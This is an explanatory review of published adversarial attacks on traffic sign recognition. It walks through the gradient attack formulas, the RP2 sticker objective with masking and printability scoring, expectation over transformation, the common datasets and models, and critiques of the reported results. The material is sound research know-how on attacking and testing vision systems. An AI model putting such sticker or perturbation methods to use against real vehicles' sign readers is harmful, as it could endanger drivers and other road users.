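# Adversarial attacks on traffic sign recognition, 2017 to 2023

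## How a camera system reads a traffic sign, and how it can be fooled

Traffic sign recognition means finding the road signs in a camera image and naming them. Driver-assistance systems use it to show the current speed limit on the dashboard, and automated vehicles need it to obey stop signs and speed limits. Neural networks now do almost all of this work. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the sign, to the light or the lens through which the camera sees it, or to the image itself, that makes the network misread a sign, miss it or detect one that is not there. Researchers published about two dozen such attacks between 2017 and 2023, and generally tested them on research models rather than on the systems that carmakers sell.

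### From camera frame to class name

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) divides the task into detection, which locates the signs in the scene, and classification, which names each one. Some systems use a separate program for each task. *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) attacks one such system, in which a Hough transform, an older image-processing routine that searches for simple shapes such as circles, marks where a sign might be. The software crops that area from the frame, resizes it to the fixed size that the network accepts, and passes it to a classifier, which returns one class, such as "speed limit 50". Resizing matters to an attacker because a distant sign covers very few pixels. The crops in GTSRB, a German collection of sign photographs, range from 15 by 15 to 250 by 250 pixels, and the fine detail of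 a pattern disappears at the smallest sizes.

Other systems use a single detector for both tasks. YOLO and Faster R-CNN, two general-purpose detectors common in the attack literature, process the whole scene and return a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. The software drops every box whose confidence falls below a threshold, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign need only lower its confidence below that threshold. A classifier can't drop a sign this way because it must assign every cut-out to one of its classes. Researchers who test on cut-outs therefore assume that the sign has already been found.

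The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, known as a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier picks the class with the highest probability. If there were only two classes, scores of 8 for "stop" and 5 for "speed limit 45" would become probabilities of about 95% and 5%. During training, a loss function measures how far the network falls short of giving the correct class full probability. The training program then calculates how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight were raised slightly, and these rates of change make up the gradient. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and run the same calculation on the pixels to find which way to shift each one to raise the loss.

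### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a class they had chosen. They altered a range of photographs so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference, and AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled all of them "ostrich".

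Random noise does far less harm than computed changes. When Szegedy and colleagues covered handwritten digits with noise so heavy that people could barely read them, a network still identified about half the digits correctly. Computed changes roughly one sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. The effect depends on the direction of the change, which an attacker has to search for.

They also found that the changes partly carry over, or transfer, between networks. Of the digit images altered to fool a network with two layers of 200 units, 20.3% also fooled a network with two layers of 100 units. In the other direction, 6.6% did. Stronger random noise fooled neither network. Transfer later allowed attacks on models whose inner workings the attacker could not see.

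Definitions of an adversarial example vary slightly. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define it as an input designed to make a model err although it resembles a valid input to a human. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, require it to be a modified version of a clean image. Neither definition fits some traffic sign attacks well, since Sitawarin and colleagues also start from arbitrary images that are not signs and change them until the classifier identifies them as signs.

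### Computing the change

The simplest method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct class, $\theta$ the network's weights, $J$ the loss and $\varepsilon$ the step size.

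A hypothetical classifier takes four pixels with brightness 0.6, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. It multiplies them by the weights 2, −1, −3 and 1, adds the products, and outputs "stop" if the total is positive and "speed limit" if it is negative. Here the total is 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.5, so the output is "stop". To raise the loss, the attacker must lower the total by darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights. Changing each pixel by $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 gives 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The total becomes 1.0 − 0.3 − 1.2 + 0.3 = −0.2, and the output changes to "speed limit".

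Changing brightness by a tenth of its range is visible, but real images need a much smaller change because they have many more pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues note that if $n$ inputs have weights of average size $m$, the step moves the total by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs while the change to each pixel stays the same. A colour cut-out of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If every weight has size 0.02, a step of 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 brightness levels, shifts the total by 0.61. Steps of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.01, which helps explain why noise is much weaker than a computed change.

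The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) caused GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, to label a panda as a "gibbon" with a step of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest brightness difference an 8-bit image can store. GoogLeNet had labelled the original image correctly. On handwritten digits, FGSM with a much larger step of 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%.

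Goodfellow and colleagues took these results as evidence that networks fail because they behave too much like the linear toy model above. That explanation is still disputed, though FGSM works whether or not it is correct. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its FGSM version crosses many separate linear pieces of the network, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear near the image.

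Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many smaller ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

After each step of size $\alpha$, the attacker recomputes the gradient $\nabla_x L$ of the loss at the new point. The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside the permitted range $S$ back to the edge of that range. FGSM is the one-step version of this attack. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that it ended at nearly the same loss every time. They conjectured from this that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better, which is why PGD became a standard test of a model's robustness.

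FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and maximise the damage. The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces a chosen class $t$:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\right)$$

The first term measures the change, and the second compares the logit $Z$ of the target class with the highest of the others. In the earlier example, with "stop" at 8 and "speed limit 45" at 5, $f$ equals 3, and it reaches zero when the two logits are equal. Setting $\kappa$ to 4 continues the search until the target leads by 4. An attacker can use this margin when he expects the attack to lose some of its effect later. The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and a binary search finds a suitable value. Carlini and Wagner's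 method succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Several 2018 attacks on traffic signs build on this method.

### One image or all of them, faint or visible

In its basic form, each of these methods computes a perturbation for a single image and must be run again for a new one. A car approaching a sign records many images a second, and the sign appears slightly larger and at a different angle in each, so a perturbation that works on only one of them is of little use on the road.

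Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that one fixed pattern can change a network's label for most images. Their program goes through a set of photographs, and whenever the current pattern fails to change the label, it adds the smallest extra change that does, then shrinks the total back to the permitted size. They computed patterns from 10,000 photographs and allowed no pixel to change by more than 10 on a scale of 255. On 50,000 other images, the patterns changed between 78% and 94% of the labels, depending on the network. The pattern computed for one network, VGG-19, also changed more than half of the labels on each of five others. The photographs covered a thousand kinds of object, whereas an attacker targeting a traffic sign needs only a pattern that works in every view of that sign.

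A faint universal pattern still covers the whole image, including the road and the sky, which an attacker can't repaint. It suits an attacker who can alter the picture between the camera and the network. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) instead confined the change to a small area and made it conspicuous, as a colourful sticker. To make the patch work in any scene, they optimised its average effect over many photographs and random positions, sizes and rotations. This technique is called expectation over transformation (EOT). When they laid the printed patch on a table beside a banana, the classifier VGG16 went from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%.

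Brown and colleagues found in digital tests that the patch worked much better than a photograph of a real toaster of the same size, so its effect did not come only from looking like the target. But it was less general than the tabletop scene suggests. On a phone application that they had not used to compute the patch, it worked only when it filled a significant part of the image.

Stickers on traffic signs, like adversarial patches, make strong, visible changes to a small part of the image. They are more constrained than patches because they must fit on the face of the sign and leave it readable to drivers, or at least look harmless to them.

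### Why traffic signs

A traffic sign is a flat plate with a simple printed design, so an experimenter can reproduce the whole sign as a poster or cover part of it with stickers. Signs are also standardised, so a pattern computed for one stop sign may fit thousands of others in the same country. Pavlitska and colleagues list ease of printing among the main reasons for the field's growth. They add that a vehicle can recognise signs only from camera images, so other sensors cannot make up for an error. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, may still detect a pedestrian the camera misses, but by their account it will not pick up the number on a speed limit sign.

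The possible consequences also drew researchers to the problem. Sitawarin and colleagues write of outcomes ranging from a life-threatening accident to a large-scale interruption of transport services, though the experiments did not measure these.

### The 2023 survey and what it records

Pavlitska and colleagues, from two research institutions in Karlsruhe, published their survey in July 2023 and describe it as the first of its kind. It covers attacks on sign classifiers and sign detectors, tested on either digital images or physical signs, and discusses defences only briefly. The survey centres on a table of 19 attacks, but some entries don't match the papers they describe.

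For each attack, the table gives the baseline model (the model the researchers developed or tested it on), the dataset, how the perturbation is computed and what it looks like. Other columns show whether the attack concerns detection, classification or both, whether it is white-box or black-box, whether it is targeted, whether anyone tested it in the real world and whether the code is public. For example, the entry for Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), a 2017 method, lists two classifiers, black and white stickers, white-box access, a real-world test and public code.

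In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the perturbation with full access to the model's architecture and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and either queries the model and observes its outputs, or computes the perturbation on another model and relies on it transferring to the target. A targeted attack must produce a wrong class chosen in advance, such as "speed limit 45" for a stop sign, while an untargeted attack may produce any wrong class.

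A mark in the black-box column can cover attackers who know quite different amounts about the model. Wiyatno and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who can observe only the model's outputs, while Akhtar and Mian also use it for one who knows something about the architecture or training procedure but not the weights. The real-world column is just as imprecise, because a photograph of a printed sign in a laboratory and a recording from a moving car get the same mark.

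No column covers what a complete vehicle does with the model's answer. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial sign recognition systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against certain functions of certain systems, but overall success rates were much lower than expected. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly keep a sign in memory after detecting it, so fooling the model on some frames may not change what the system reports.

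## The datasets and models that were attacked

Each attack success rate is measured on one model trained on one set of photographs, and researchers have reused the same few models and datasets. Of the 19 attacks in the table from the 2023 survey by Pavlitska and colleagues, 13 use GTSRB, a German dataset, and five use LISA, an American one. Nine attacks target LISA-CNN, GTSRB-CNN, CNN-STN or a close variant of these classifiers. Six others target YOLO or Faster R-CNN.

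### The photographs

*Man vs. Computer* (2012) describes how Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues built the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). They cut 51,840 images in 43 classes from about ten hours of daytime video they recorded on German roads in 2010. Each image shows a single sign with a narrow margin, so the dataset supports classification but not detection. Because a passing car films the same sign many times, they kept 30 images of each sign, evenly spaced along the approach. They put all 30 in either the training set or the test set so that a network could not score well by memorizing individual signs.

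Thirty-two volunteers tested on the same images averaged 98.84% accuracy, and the best individual reached 99.22%. A committee of neural networks reached 99.46%. More than 70% of the best individual's errors were on speed limit signs, whose digits are hard to tell apart at low resolution.

The Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum also released a dataset for detection, the German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark (GTSDB), in 2013. According to the institute's *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, it has 900 whole road scenes, 600 for training and 300 for evaluation. Each scene contains up to six signs, between 16 and 128 pixels across. The benchmark scores only three broad groups: prohibitory, danger and mandatory signs.

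LISA contains signs from the United States. UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* lists 47 sign types and 7,855 labelled signs on 6,610 video frames. Several cameras recorded the frames, some in greyscale, and the smallest signs measure 6 by 6 pixels. The labels give each sign's type and position, so LISA supports detection as well as classification. Most attackers, however, cut out the signs and use them to train classifiers. Because some types are very rare, they usually keep only the 16 or 17 most common.

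*Traffic-Sign Detection and Classification in the Wild* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2016) argued that the two German benchmarks no longer represented the real task. Programs had reached perfect or near-perfect scores on both. But in GTSRB the sign fills most of the image, and there are no other objects to reject. In an ordinary street photograph, a sign often covers less than 1% of the image.

Zhu and colleagues' collection, Tsinghua-Tencent 100K (TT100K), uses street panoramas from five Chinese cities, cut into 2048 by 2048 pixel images. Only 10,000 of the 100,000 images contain signs. They trained their network on the 45 classes with at least 100 examples. The version for training YOLO in Ultralytics' *TT100K Dataset* has 16,817 images and keeps all 221 classes, so two models described as "trained on TT100K" may have learned from quite different data.

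The most varied collection comes from Mapillary, a platform where the public uploads street photographs. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, 2019) describes 100,000 images from around the world, taken with cameras from more than 200 manufacturers, and defines 313 classes. Annotators labelled every sign in 52,453 of the images, and a program labelled some of the signs in the rest by matching them with nearby photographs. Mapillary (2019) announced the collection in June 2019, and its images range from 1 to more than 16 megapixels, although the 2023 survey dates it to 2017 and gives it a single resolution.

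COCO is a general dataset of everyday scenes, with 328,000 images and 2.5 million labelled objects according to *A comprehensive overview of deep learning models for object detection from videos/images* (2026). *Microsoft COCO* (2014) lists 91 categories. The first release left out 11 of them, and "stop sign" is the only traffic sign among the remaining 80. A detector trained on COCO can therefore miss a stop sign or label it as another kind of object, such as a vase, but it can't label it as a speed limit sign.

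| Dataset | Country | Images | Sign classes | Image size (pixels) | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Germany | 51,840 | 43 | 15 by 15 to 250 by 250 | Classification |
| GTSDB | Germany | 900 | 3 groups | 1360 by 800 | Detection |
| LISA | United States | 6,610 | 47 | 640 by 480 to 1024 by 522 | Both |
| TT100K | China | 100,000, of which 10,000 with signs | 221, of which 45 common | 2048 by 2048 | Both |
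| Mapillary | Worldwide | 100,000 | 313 | 1 to over 16 megapixels | Both |
| COCO | Not specific | 328,000 | 1 (stop sign) | Varies | Detection of general objects |

### The three usual classifiers

All three are convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge or a corner. Later layers combine these responses into larger shapes, and a final, fully connected layer turns them into class scores. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner, 2024) compares versions of these networks that each take an image of 32 by 32 pixels.

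*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) introduced LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN as targets for its sticker method, RP2. LISA-CNN has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, with about 0.7 million parameters (adjustable weights). Eykholt and colleagues took the design from Cleverhans, a public software library for research on adversarial examples, and trained the model on the 17 most common signs in LISA.

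The network classified only 91% of the unaltered test images correctly. These errors did not directly inflate the attack results, because the researchers counted an altered sign as a success only if the network classified the unaltered sign correctly from the same distance and angle. But 91% is a poor score for traffic sign recognition. Other networks were already exceeding 98% with more than twice as many classes, though on a different dataset.

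GTSRB-CNN is much larger, with about 16.5 million parameters. It follows a network by Sermanet and LeCun, which scored 98.31% in the 2011 GTSRB competition. It passes the output of earlier convolutional layers, as well as the last one, to the classifying layer, so the classification uses both fine detail and overall shape. Most convolutional networks pass on only the last layer's output. The competition version converted every image to greyscale first.

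Eykholt and colleagues used a public copy of the design and reached 95.7% accuracy on their test set. They had no German stop signs for their physical experiments, so they replaced the German stop signs in GTSRB with US ones from LISA. The resulting classifier was trained on American stop signs and German speed limits, a combination that no country uses. All its stop sign training images also came from different cameras than the rest of its training data, so the network may have learned to recognise the cameras as well as the sign. However, it correctly classified 99.4% of 181 stop sign photographs that Eykholt and colleagues took themselves, so it had not simply memorised the LISA images.

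CNN-STN (called CNN-ST in the 2023 survey) is a more recent design by García, Álvarez and Soria-Morillo. It combines convolutional layers with spatial transformers, small sub-networks that estimate how to shift, rotate or scale their input and then straighten it for the next layers. A sign photographed at an angle should therefore look more like one photographed from the front. The design has only about 0.86 million parameters, but the survey reports better results for it on GTSRB than for earlier networks.

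### The detectors

There are two broad kinds of detector. A two-stage detector first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each region. R-CNN, an early version, was very slow because it used a separate program to find the regions and then ran a large network on each one. Faster R-CNN, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, computes one set of image features and uses it both to propose regions and to classify them. This raised the speed to about five images a second on a powerful graphics processor. YOLO, a one-stage detector, predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. Ertler and colleagues note that one-stage detectors are generally faster but less accurate. How an attack works depends partly on whether the detector has one stage or two.

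YOLO is a series of networks. The attacks of 2017 and 2018 targeted YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN, with COCO as the main dataset, while a 2021 attack targeted YOLOv5 with TT100K. The early attacks could test only whether the detector missed a stop sign or mistook it for some other everyday object, while the 2021 attack could also try to make the detector mistake one traffic sign for another.

General-purpose detectors have trouble detecting distant signs, even unaltered ones. On TT100K, Zhu and colleagues found that Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN, detected only 24% of signs up to 32 pixels across, compared with 86% of those above 96 pixels. Their own network, designed for small objects, detected 87% of the small signs. Ertler and colleagues saw a similar gap with Faster R-CNN on the Mapillary images. When they shrank the images to at most 2048 pixels, its average precision, a score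 out of 100 that penalises both missed signs and false alarms, was about 52 for small signs and 95 for large ones. An experiment on hiding a distant sign therefore needs a comparison with an unaltered sign at the same distance, because the detector might have missed the sign without the attack.

Ertler and colleagues also tried training Faster R-CNN to distinguish all 313 classes, but the results were too poor to use. They instead trained it to find signs of any kind and passed the cropped images to a separate classifier with seven convolutional layers. Attacks on classifiers are therefore still relevant to systems that use a modern detector.

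### Eight architectures on two datasets

For years, researchers attacked LISA-CNN on LISA and GTSRB-CNN on GTSRB, so they couldn't tell whether a result was due to the network or the images. In 2024, Pavlitska and colleagues trained both networks on both datasets, along with CNN-STN and five general image classifiers that were similar in size to GTSRB-CNN or smaller. For LISA, they used a version with 6,834 images in 16 classes and kept a fifth of the images for testing. They trained every network with the same settings for 100 passes through the data.

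| Network | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy on LISA | Accuracy on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 0.7 | 99.71% | 98.13% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 16.5 | 99.78% | 98.91% |
| CNN-STN | 0.9 | 99.85% | 99.43% |
| ResNet18 | 11.2 | 99.85% | 99.18% |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 | 99.71% | 98.36% |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.0 | 99.63% | 98.09% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 2.3 | 99.27% | 96.06% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 | 99.34% | 98.73% |

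The networks differ little on LISA. The best misread two of about 1,367 images (a fifth of 6,834), and the worst misread ten.

LISA-CNN's 99.71% accuracy is also well above the 91% of 2017. The training method and the number of classes had changed, but how the images were split may matter too. LISA shows the same physical signs in several frames, so a random split would put nearly identical images in the training and test sets, which the makers of GTSRB took care to avoid. Pavlitska and colleagues give the proportions of their split but do not say whether it kept the frames of each sign together.

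Their attack is white-box and targeted, and it works in two steps, much like RP2. The first step computes a perturbation over the whole face of the sign and keeps only the area where it is strongest. The second step starts again inside that area and uses a form of expectation over transformation (EOT), with random rotations, shifts and colour changes. Both steps minimise a weighted sum:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \beta_1 L_{\text{color}}(N) + \beta_2 L_{\text{reg}}(N) + \beta_3 L_{\text{ce}}$$

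Here $N$ is the perturbation, and $L_{\text{ce}}$ measures how far the network is from predicting the class the attacker wants. $L_{\text{color}}$ adds up the squared differences between the red, green and blue parts of the perturbation, so a high $\beta_1$ pushes the perturbation towards white, grey and black, like dirt or graffiti. $L_{\text{reg}}$ grows with the amount of change. For an "inconspicuous" attack, Pavlitska and colleagues set $\beta_1$ to 1 and $\beta_3$ to 4 in the second step. For a "visible" attack, they set $\beta_1$ to 0, which allows any colour.

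They first tried the attacks on digital images. On each dataset, they altered a stop sign and a "speed limit 30" sign, each with one target class, for a total of four sign-target pairs. For every network, they report the predicted class and its confidence, not a success rate over many images.

On LISA, the inconspicuous attack made GTSRB-CNN classify a stop sign as "speed limit 45" with 80% confidence, and CNN-STN with 89%. It also fooled three of the five general networks, but their confidence was lower, at 31% for ResNet18, 35% for DenseNet and 47% for EfficientNet. The visible attack raised confidence to 89% for ResNet18 and 90% for DenseNet. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, LISA-CNN was the easiest network to fool, and MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 resisted both attacks.

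The GTSRB results are harder to interpret, because Pavlitska and colleagues found that networks trained on GTSRB tended to misread even unaltered signs. DenseNet's answer for the clean stop sign had a confidence of only 28%, and MobileNetV2's only 37%. Both networks scored about 98% on the GTSRB test set, so the stop sign picture was probably unlike their training images.

For the physical test, Pavlitska and colleagues printed the altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. They call this a "drive-through", though it involved no vehicle. None of the networks mistook the unaltered sign for the target class. The figures below are the share of views in which the network predicted the target class.

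| Network | LISA, inconspicuous | LISA, visible | GTSRB, inconspicuous | GTSRB, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% | 1.71% | 39.14% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 52.01% | 61.0% | 2.71% | 4.62% |
| CNN-STN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A rate of 0% does not mean that the network read the sign correctly, since it may have given a third class.

Pavlitska and colleagues write that the attacks on CNN-STN worked in three of the four printed cases, but their table shows that only one worked. They may have meant that three failed, because they go on to discuss why the results were poor. On LISA, the digital attacks made CNN-STN give the wrong class with 89% and nearly 100% confidence, but the printed versions never succeeded. The computed changes were almost invisible, and a printer or camera can easily lose such faint detail, though Pavlitska and colleagues do not think this fully explains the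 gap.

They conclude that the three usual classifiers are easier to fool than general ones and recommend testing new attacks on a wider range of networks. The recommendation is sound, but the evidence for the conclusion is thin. It comes from four pairs of sign and target, and the printed tests included none of the five general networks. In the one pair described above, most of the general networks also gave the wrong answer and differed from the usual three mainly in being less confident.

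MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, the two that resisted, may not be robust either. Pavlitska and colleagues list only one group of settings for each kind of attack, and different settings might have worked better on these two models. Defensive distillation also looked strong until Carlini and Wagner tried a better method. The 2023 survey lists earlier attacks on other general networks: VGG16, ResNet-34, GoogLeNet and DenseNet.

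The choice of dataset mattered at least as much as the choice of network. The inconspicuous attack on LISA-CNN succeeded in every view when the network was trained on LISA, but in fewer than 2% of views when it was trained on GTSRB. Pavlitska and colleagues suspect that LISA's smaller size makes networks trained on it more vulnerable. The comparison is imperfect because GTSRB has no "speed limit 45" class, so the target class changed along with the training images. Even so, an attack's success rate against LISA-CNN trained on LISA is a poor guide to its success rate against another classifier, or against LISA-CNN trained on other images.

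## Making a perturbation survive printing, distance and angle

An attacker who alters a real sign controls the image that the network receives only indirectly, because the printer and the camera both change the perturbation. These changes degrade faint patterns most. In 2017, two groups published methods that account for them while computing the perturbation. Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) was designed for road signs, and expectation over transformation (EOT) works for any image or object.

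### What printing and photographing destroy

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, altered photographs of everyday objects, printed them on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone from roughly straight in front. They cropped the pictures and ran them through Inception v3, a general image classifier. They measured the destruction rate: of the altered images that had fooled the classifier as files, the share it classified correctly after they were printed and photographed.

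Whether a perturbation survived depended heavily on the method used to generate it. With changes of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255, 12.5% of the images made with FGSM, a one-step method, no longer fooled the classifier after being printed and photographed. For an iterative method that aimed for the least likely class, the figure was 72.2%. The iterative method was much stronger on screen, but it relies on fine adjustments between neighbouring pixels, which are easily lost. When Kurakin and colleagues kept only images that had fooled the classifier on screen with at least 80% confidence, the iterative method's failure rate rose to 87.5%.

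They also applied single distortions to the image files to see which ones removed the adversarial effect. Changing brightness or contrast removed it from fewer than 5% of the FGSM images and fewer than 20% of the least robust kind. Blur, noise and JPEG compression removed it far more often, from up to 80% or 90% of the images made with iterative methods.

Distance acts much like blur. When a stop sign 76 cm high fills a crop of 32 by 32 pixels, each pixel covers about 2.4 cm of the sign, and any finer pattern averages out. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to a few metres for a full-size sign. For an iterative attack on the detector YOLO, the destruction rate (the share of adversarial images that no longer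 fooled the detector once photographed) rose from 32% at the shorter distance to 86% at the longer one. They concluded that a car would misread such a sign only from a small range of distances and would read it correctly in most frames.

The experiment supports a weaker claim than the title makes. At 1.5 metres YOLO detected only 28% of the unaltered printed signs, so the comparison there rests on a small part of the sample. Greater distance also did not always help the detector. Lu and colleagues tested coarser FGSM patterns, computed on a sign classifier, and YOLO detected these signs 70% as often as unaltered ones at 0.5 metres but only 23% as often at 1.5 metres. A pattern seems to have a distance at which it works best. Lu and colleagues used attacks designed for one fixed view, and they left open whether anyone could compute a pattern that works in most views.

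Eykholt and colleagues, who designed RP2, describe two problems besides distance. A printer can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, and it reproduces the others with some error. The background, which the attacker can't alter, also changes as the car moves.

### The RP2 objective, term by term

RP2 starts from the problem for a single image $x$. The attacker looks for a small perturbation $\delta$ that makes the classifier $f_\theta$ return the target class $y^*$, and he finds it by minimising

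$$\lambda\,\|\delta\|_p + J\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y^*\right)$$

The loss $J$ measures how far the network's output is from the target class. With the usual cross-entropy loss, $J$ is about 3.0 when the network gives the target a probability of 5%, and about 0.05 when it gives 95%. The other term is the size of the perturbation, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to $J$. So far this closely resembles Carlini and Wagner's attack.

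The mask $M_x$ keeps changes off the background. It is a grid with the same dimensions as the classifier's input, with ones where the attacker may change the image and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying $\delta$ by it removes every change outside the permitted area. For a poster, that area is the whole face of the sign. For stickers, Eykholt and colleagues shaped the mask like graffiti, on the theory that people are used to vandalised signs and ignore them, but they did not test this on drivers.

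To deal with distance and angle, RP2 replaces the single image with many images $x_i$ of the same sign and averages the loss over them. Suppose that, across three photographs, one pattern gives the target class probabilities of 99%, 10% and 10%, while another gives 70% each time. The average losses are about 1.54 and 0.36, so the optimization selects the second pattern even though the first has the best single result.

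Eykholt and colleagues photographed real signs from different distances and angles and in different light. They added synthetic variety by cropping the photographs at random, changing their brightness and distorting their geometry. They call the resulting distribution of images $X^V$.

The same physical sticker has to work in all these images, but it looks different in each, so the alignment function $T_i$ transforms the pattern to match the sign in photograph $i$. If the sign is rotated, $T_i$ rotates the pattern in the same way before the program adds it. Without this step, the program would optimise a pattern that stayed at fixed pixel positions while the sign's position changed between photographs.

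The last term is the non-printability score (NPS):

$$\mathrm{NPS} = \sum_{\hat p \in R(\delta)}\ \prod_{p' \in P} |\hat p - p'|$$

Here $R(\delta)$ is the set of colours in the perturbation and $P$ is the set of colours that the printer can produce. For each colour in the perturbation, the score adds the product of that colour's distances from all the printable colours. The product is zero if the colour matches any printable one. For example, if a printer can produce only two greys, 0.1 and 0.9, a pixel of 0.9 adds nothing to the score, while a pixel of 0.5 adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Minimising the score therefore pulls each colour towards one that the printer can produce.

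Put together, the objective is

$$\underset{\delta}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \ \lambda\,\|M_x\cdot\delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\, J\left(f_\theta\left(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)\right),\,y^*\right)$$

The program computes the gradient of this sum with respect to $\delta$, adjusts the pattern slightly and repeats.

The accuracy of the printability score depends on its palette, the set of colours it treats as printable. The score comes from a 2016 attack in which Sharif and colleagues printed spectacle frames to fool face recognition. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, Sharif's team printed a chart covering a fifth of the RGB colour space, photographed it, and treated the colours in the photograph as printable. But Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) write in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* that researchers typically compute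 the score against a generic set of colours instead of measuring their own printer's output.

Shrestha and colleagues measured their printer's colours by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours, then computed decals for vehicle roofs seen from the air. In simulation, restricting the decals to the measured colours raised the success rate on three of six models that label every pixel of an image, and lowered it on two of four detectors. When they printed and photographed the decals, these had no detectable effect on the models, though the test was too small to rule out the success rate predicted in simulation. The study did not involve traffic signs, but its results suggest that allowing for the printer's colours does not always weaken an attack and is not enough to make one work in print.

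### Finding where the stickers go

Eykholt and colleagues noticed that the same method worked better or worse depending on where they placed the mask. They supposed that some areas of a sign are more vulnerable to attack than others, and they searched for the vulnerable areas in two passes.

In the first pass, the mask covers the whole face of the sign and the size term uses the $L_1$ norm, which adds up the absolute changes. Under this norm, changing one pixel by 0.5 counts the same as changing ten pixels by 0.05 each. Spreading the change out doesn't reduce the size term, so the program concentrates the change where each unit lowers the loss most and leaves most other pixels unchanged. The changed areas show where the sign is most vulnerable, and the attacker places the mask over them.

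The second pass starts again inside the new mask with the $L_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of squares. The penalty for the single change of 0.5 is still 0.5, but the penalty for the ten changes of 0.05 is now only about 0.16. The program therefore tends to spread the change over the whole permitted area rather than change a few pixels a lot, which suits a sticker with a definite shape.

The picture from the first pass only guides where the masks go, so placing them before the second pass takes judgement. Eykholt and colleagues do not compare these masks with randomly placed ones, so the gain from the search is unknown.

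### Synthetic views or photographs of the real sign

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced EOT at about the same time. Their objective also averages over views:

$$\underset{x'}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\log P(y_t\mid t(x'))-\lambda\,\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\|_2\right]$$

The attacker chooses a distribution $T$ of transformations, such as rotations and changes of scale. At each step the program draws new transformations $t$ from $T$, applies them to the altered image $x'$ and raises the probability of the target class $y_t$. This has the same purpose as lowering $J$ in RP2. The second term limits the visible change, measured in LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see. EOT measures that change after the transformation, as the classifier receives it,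 whereas RP2 measures the pattern itself.

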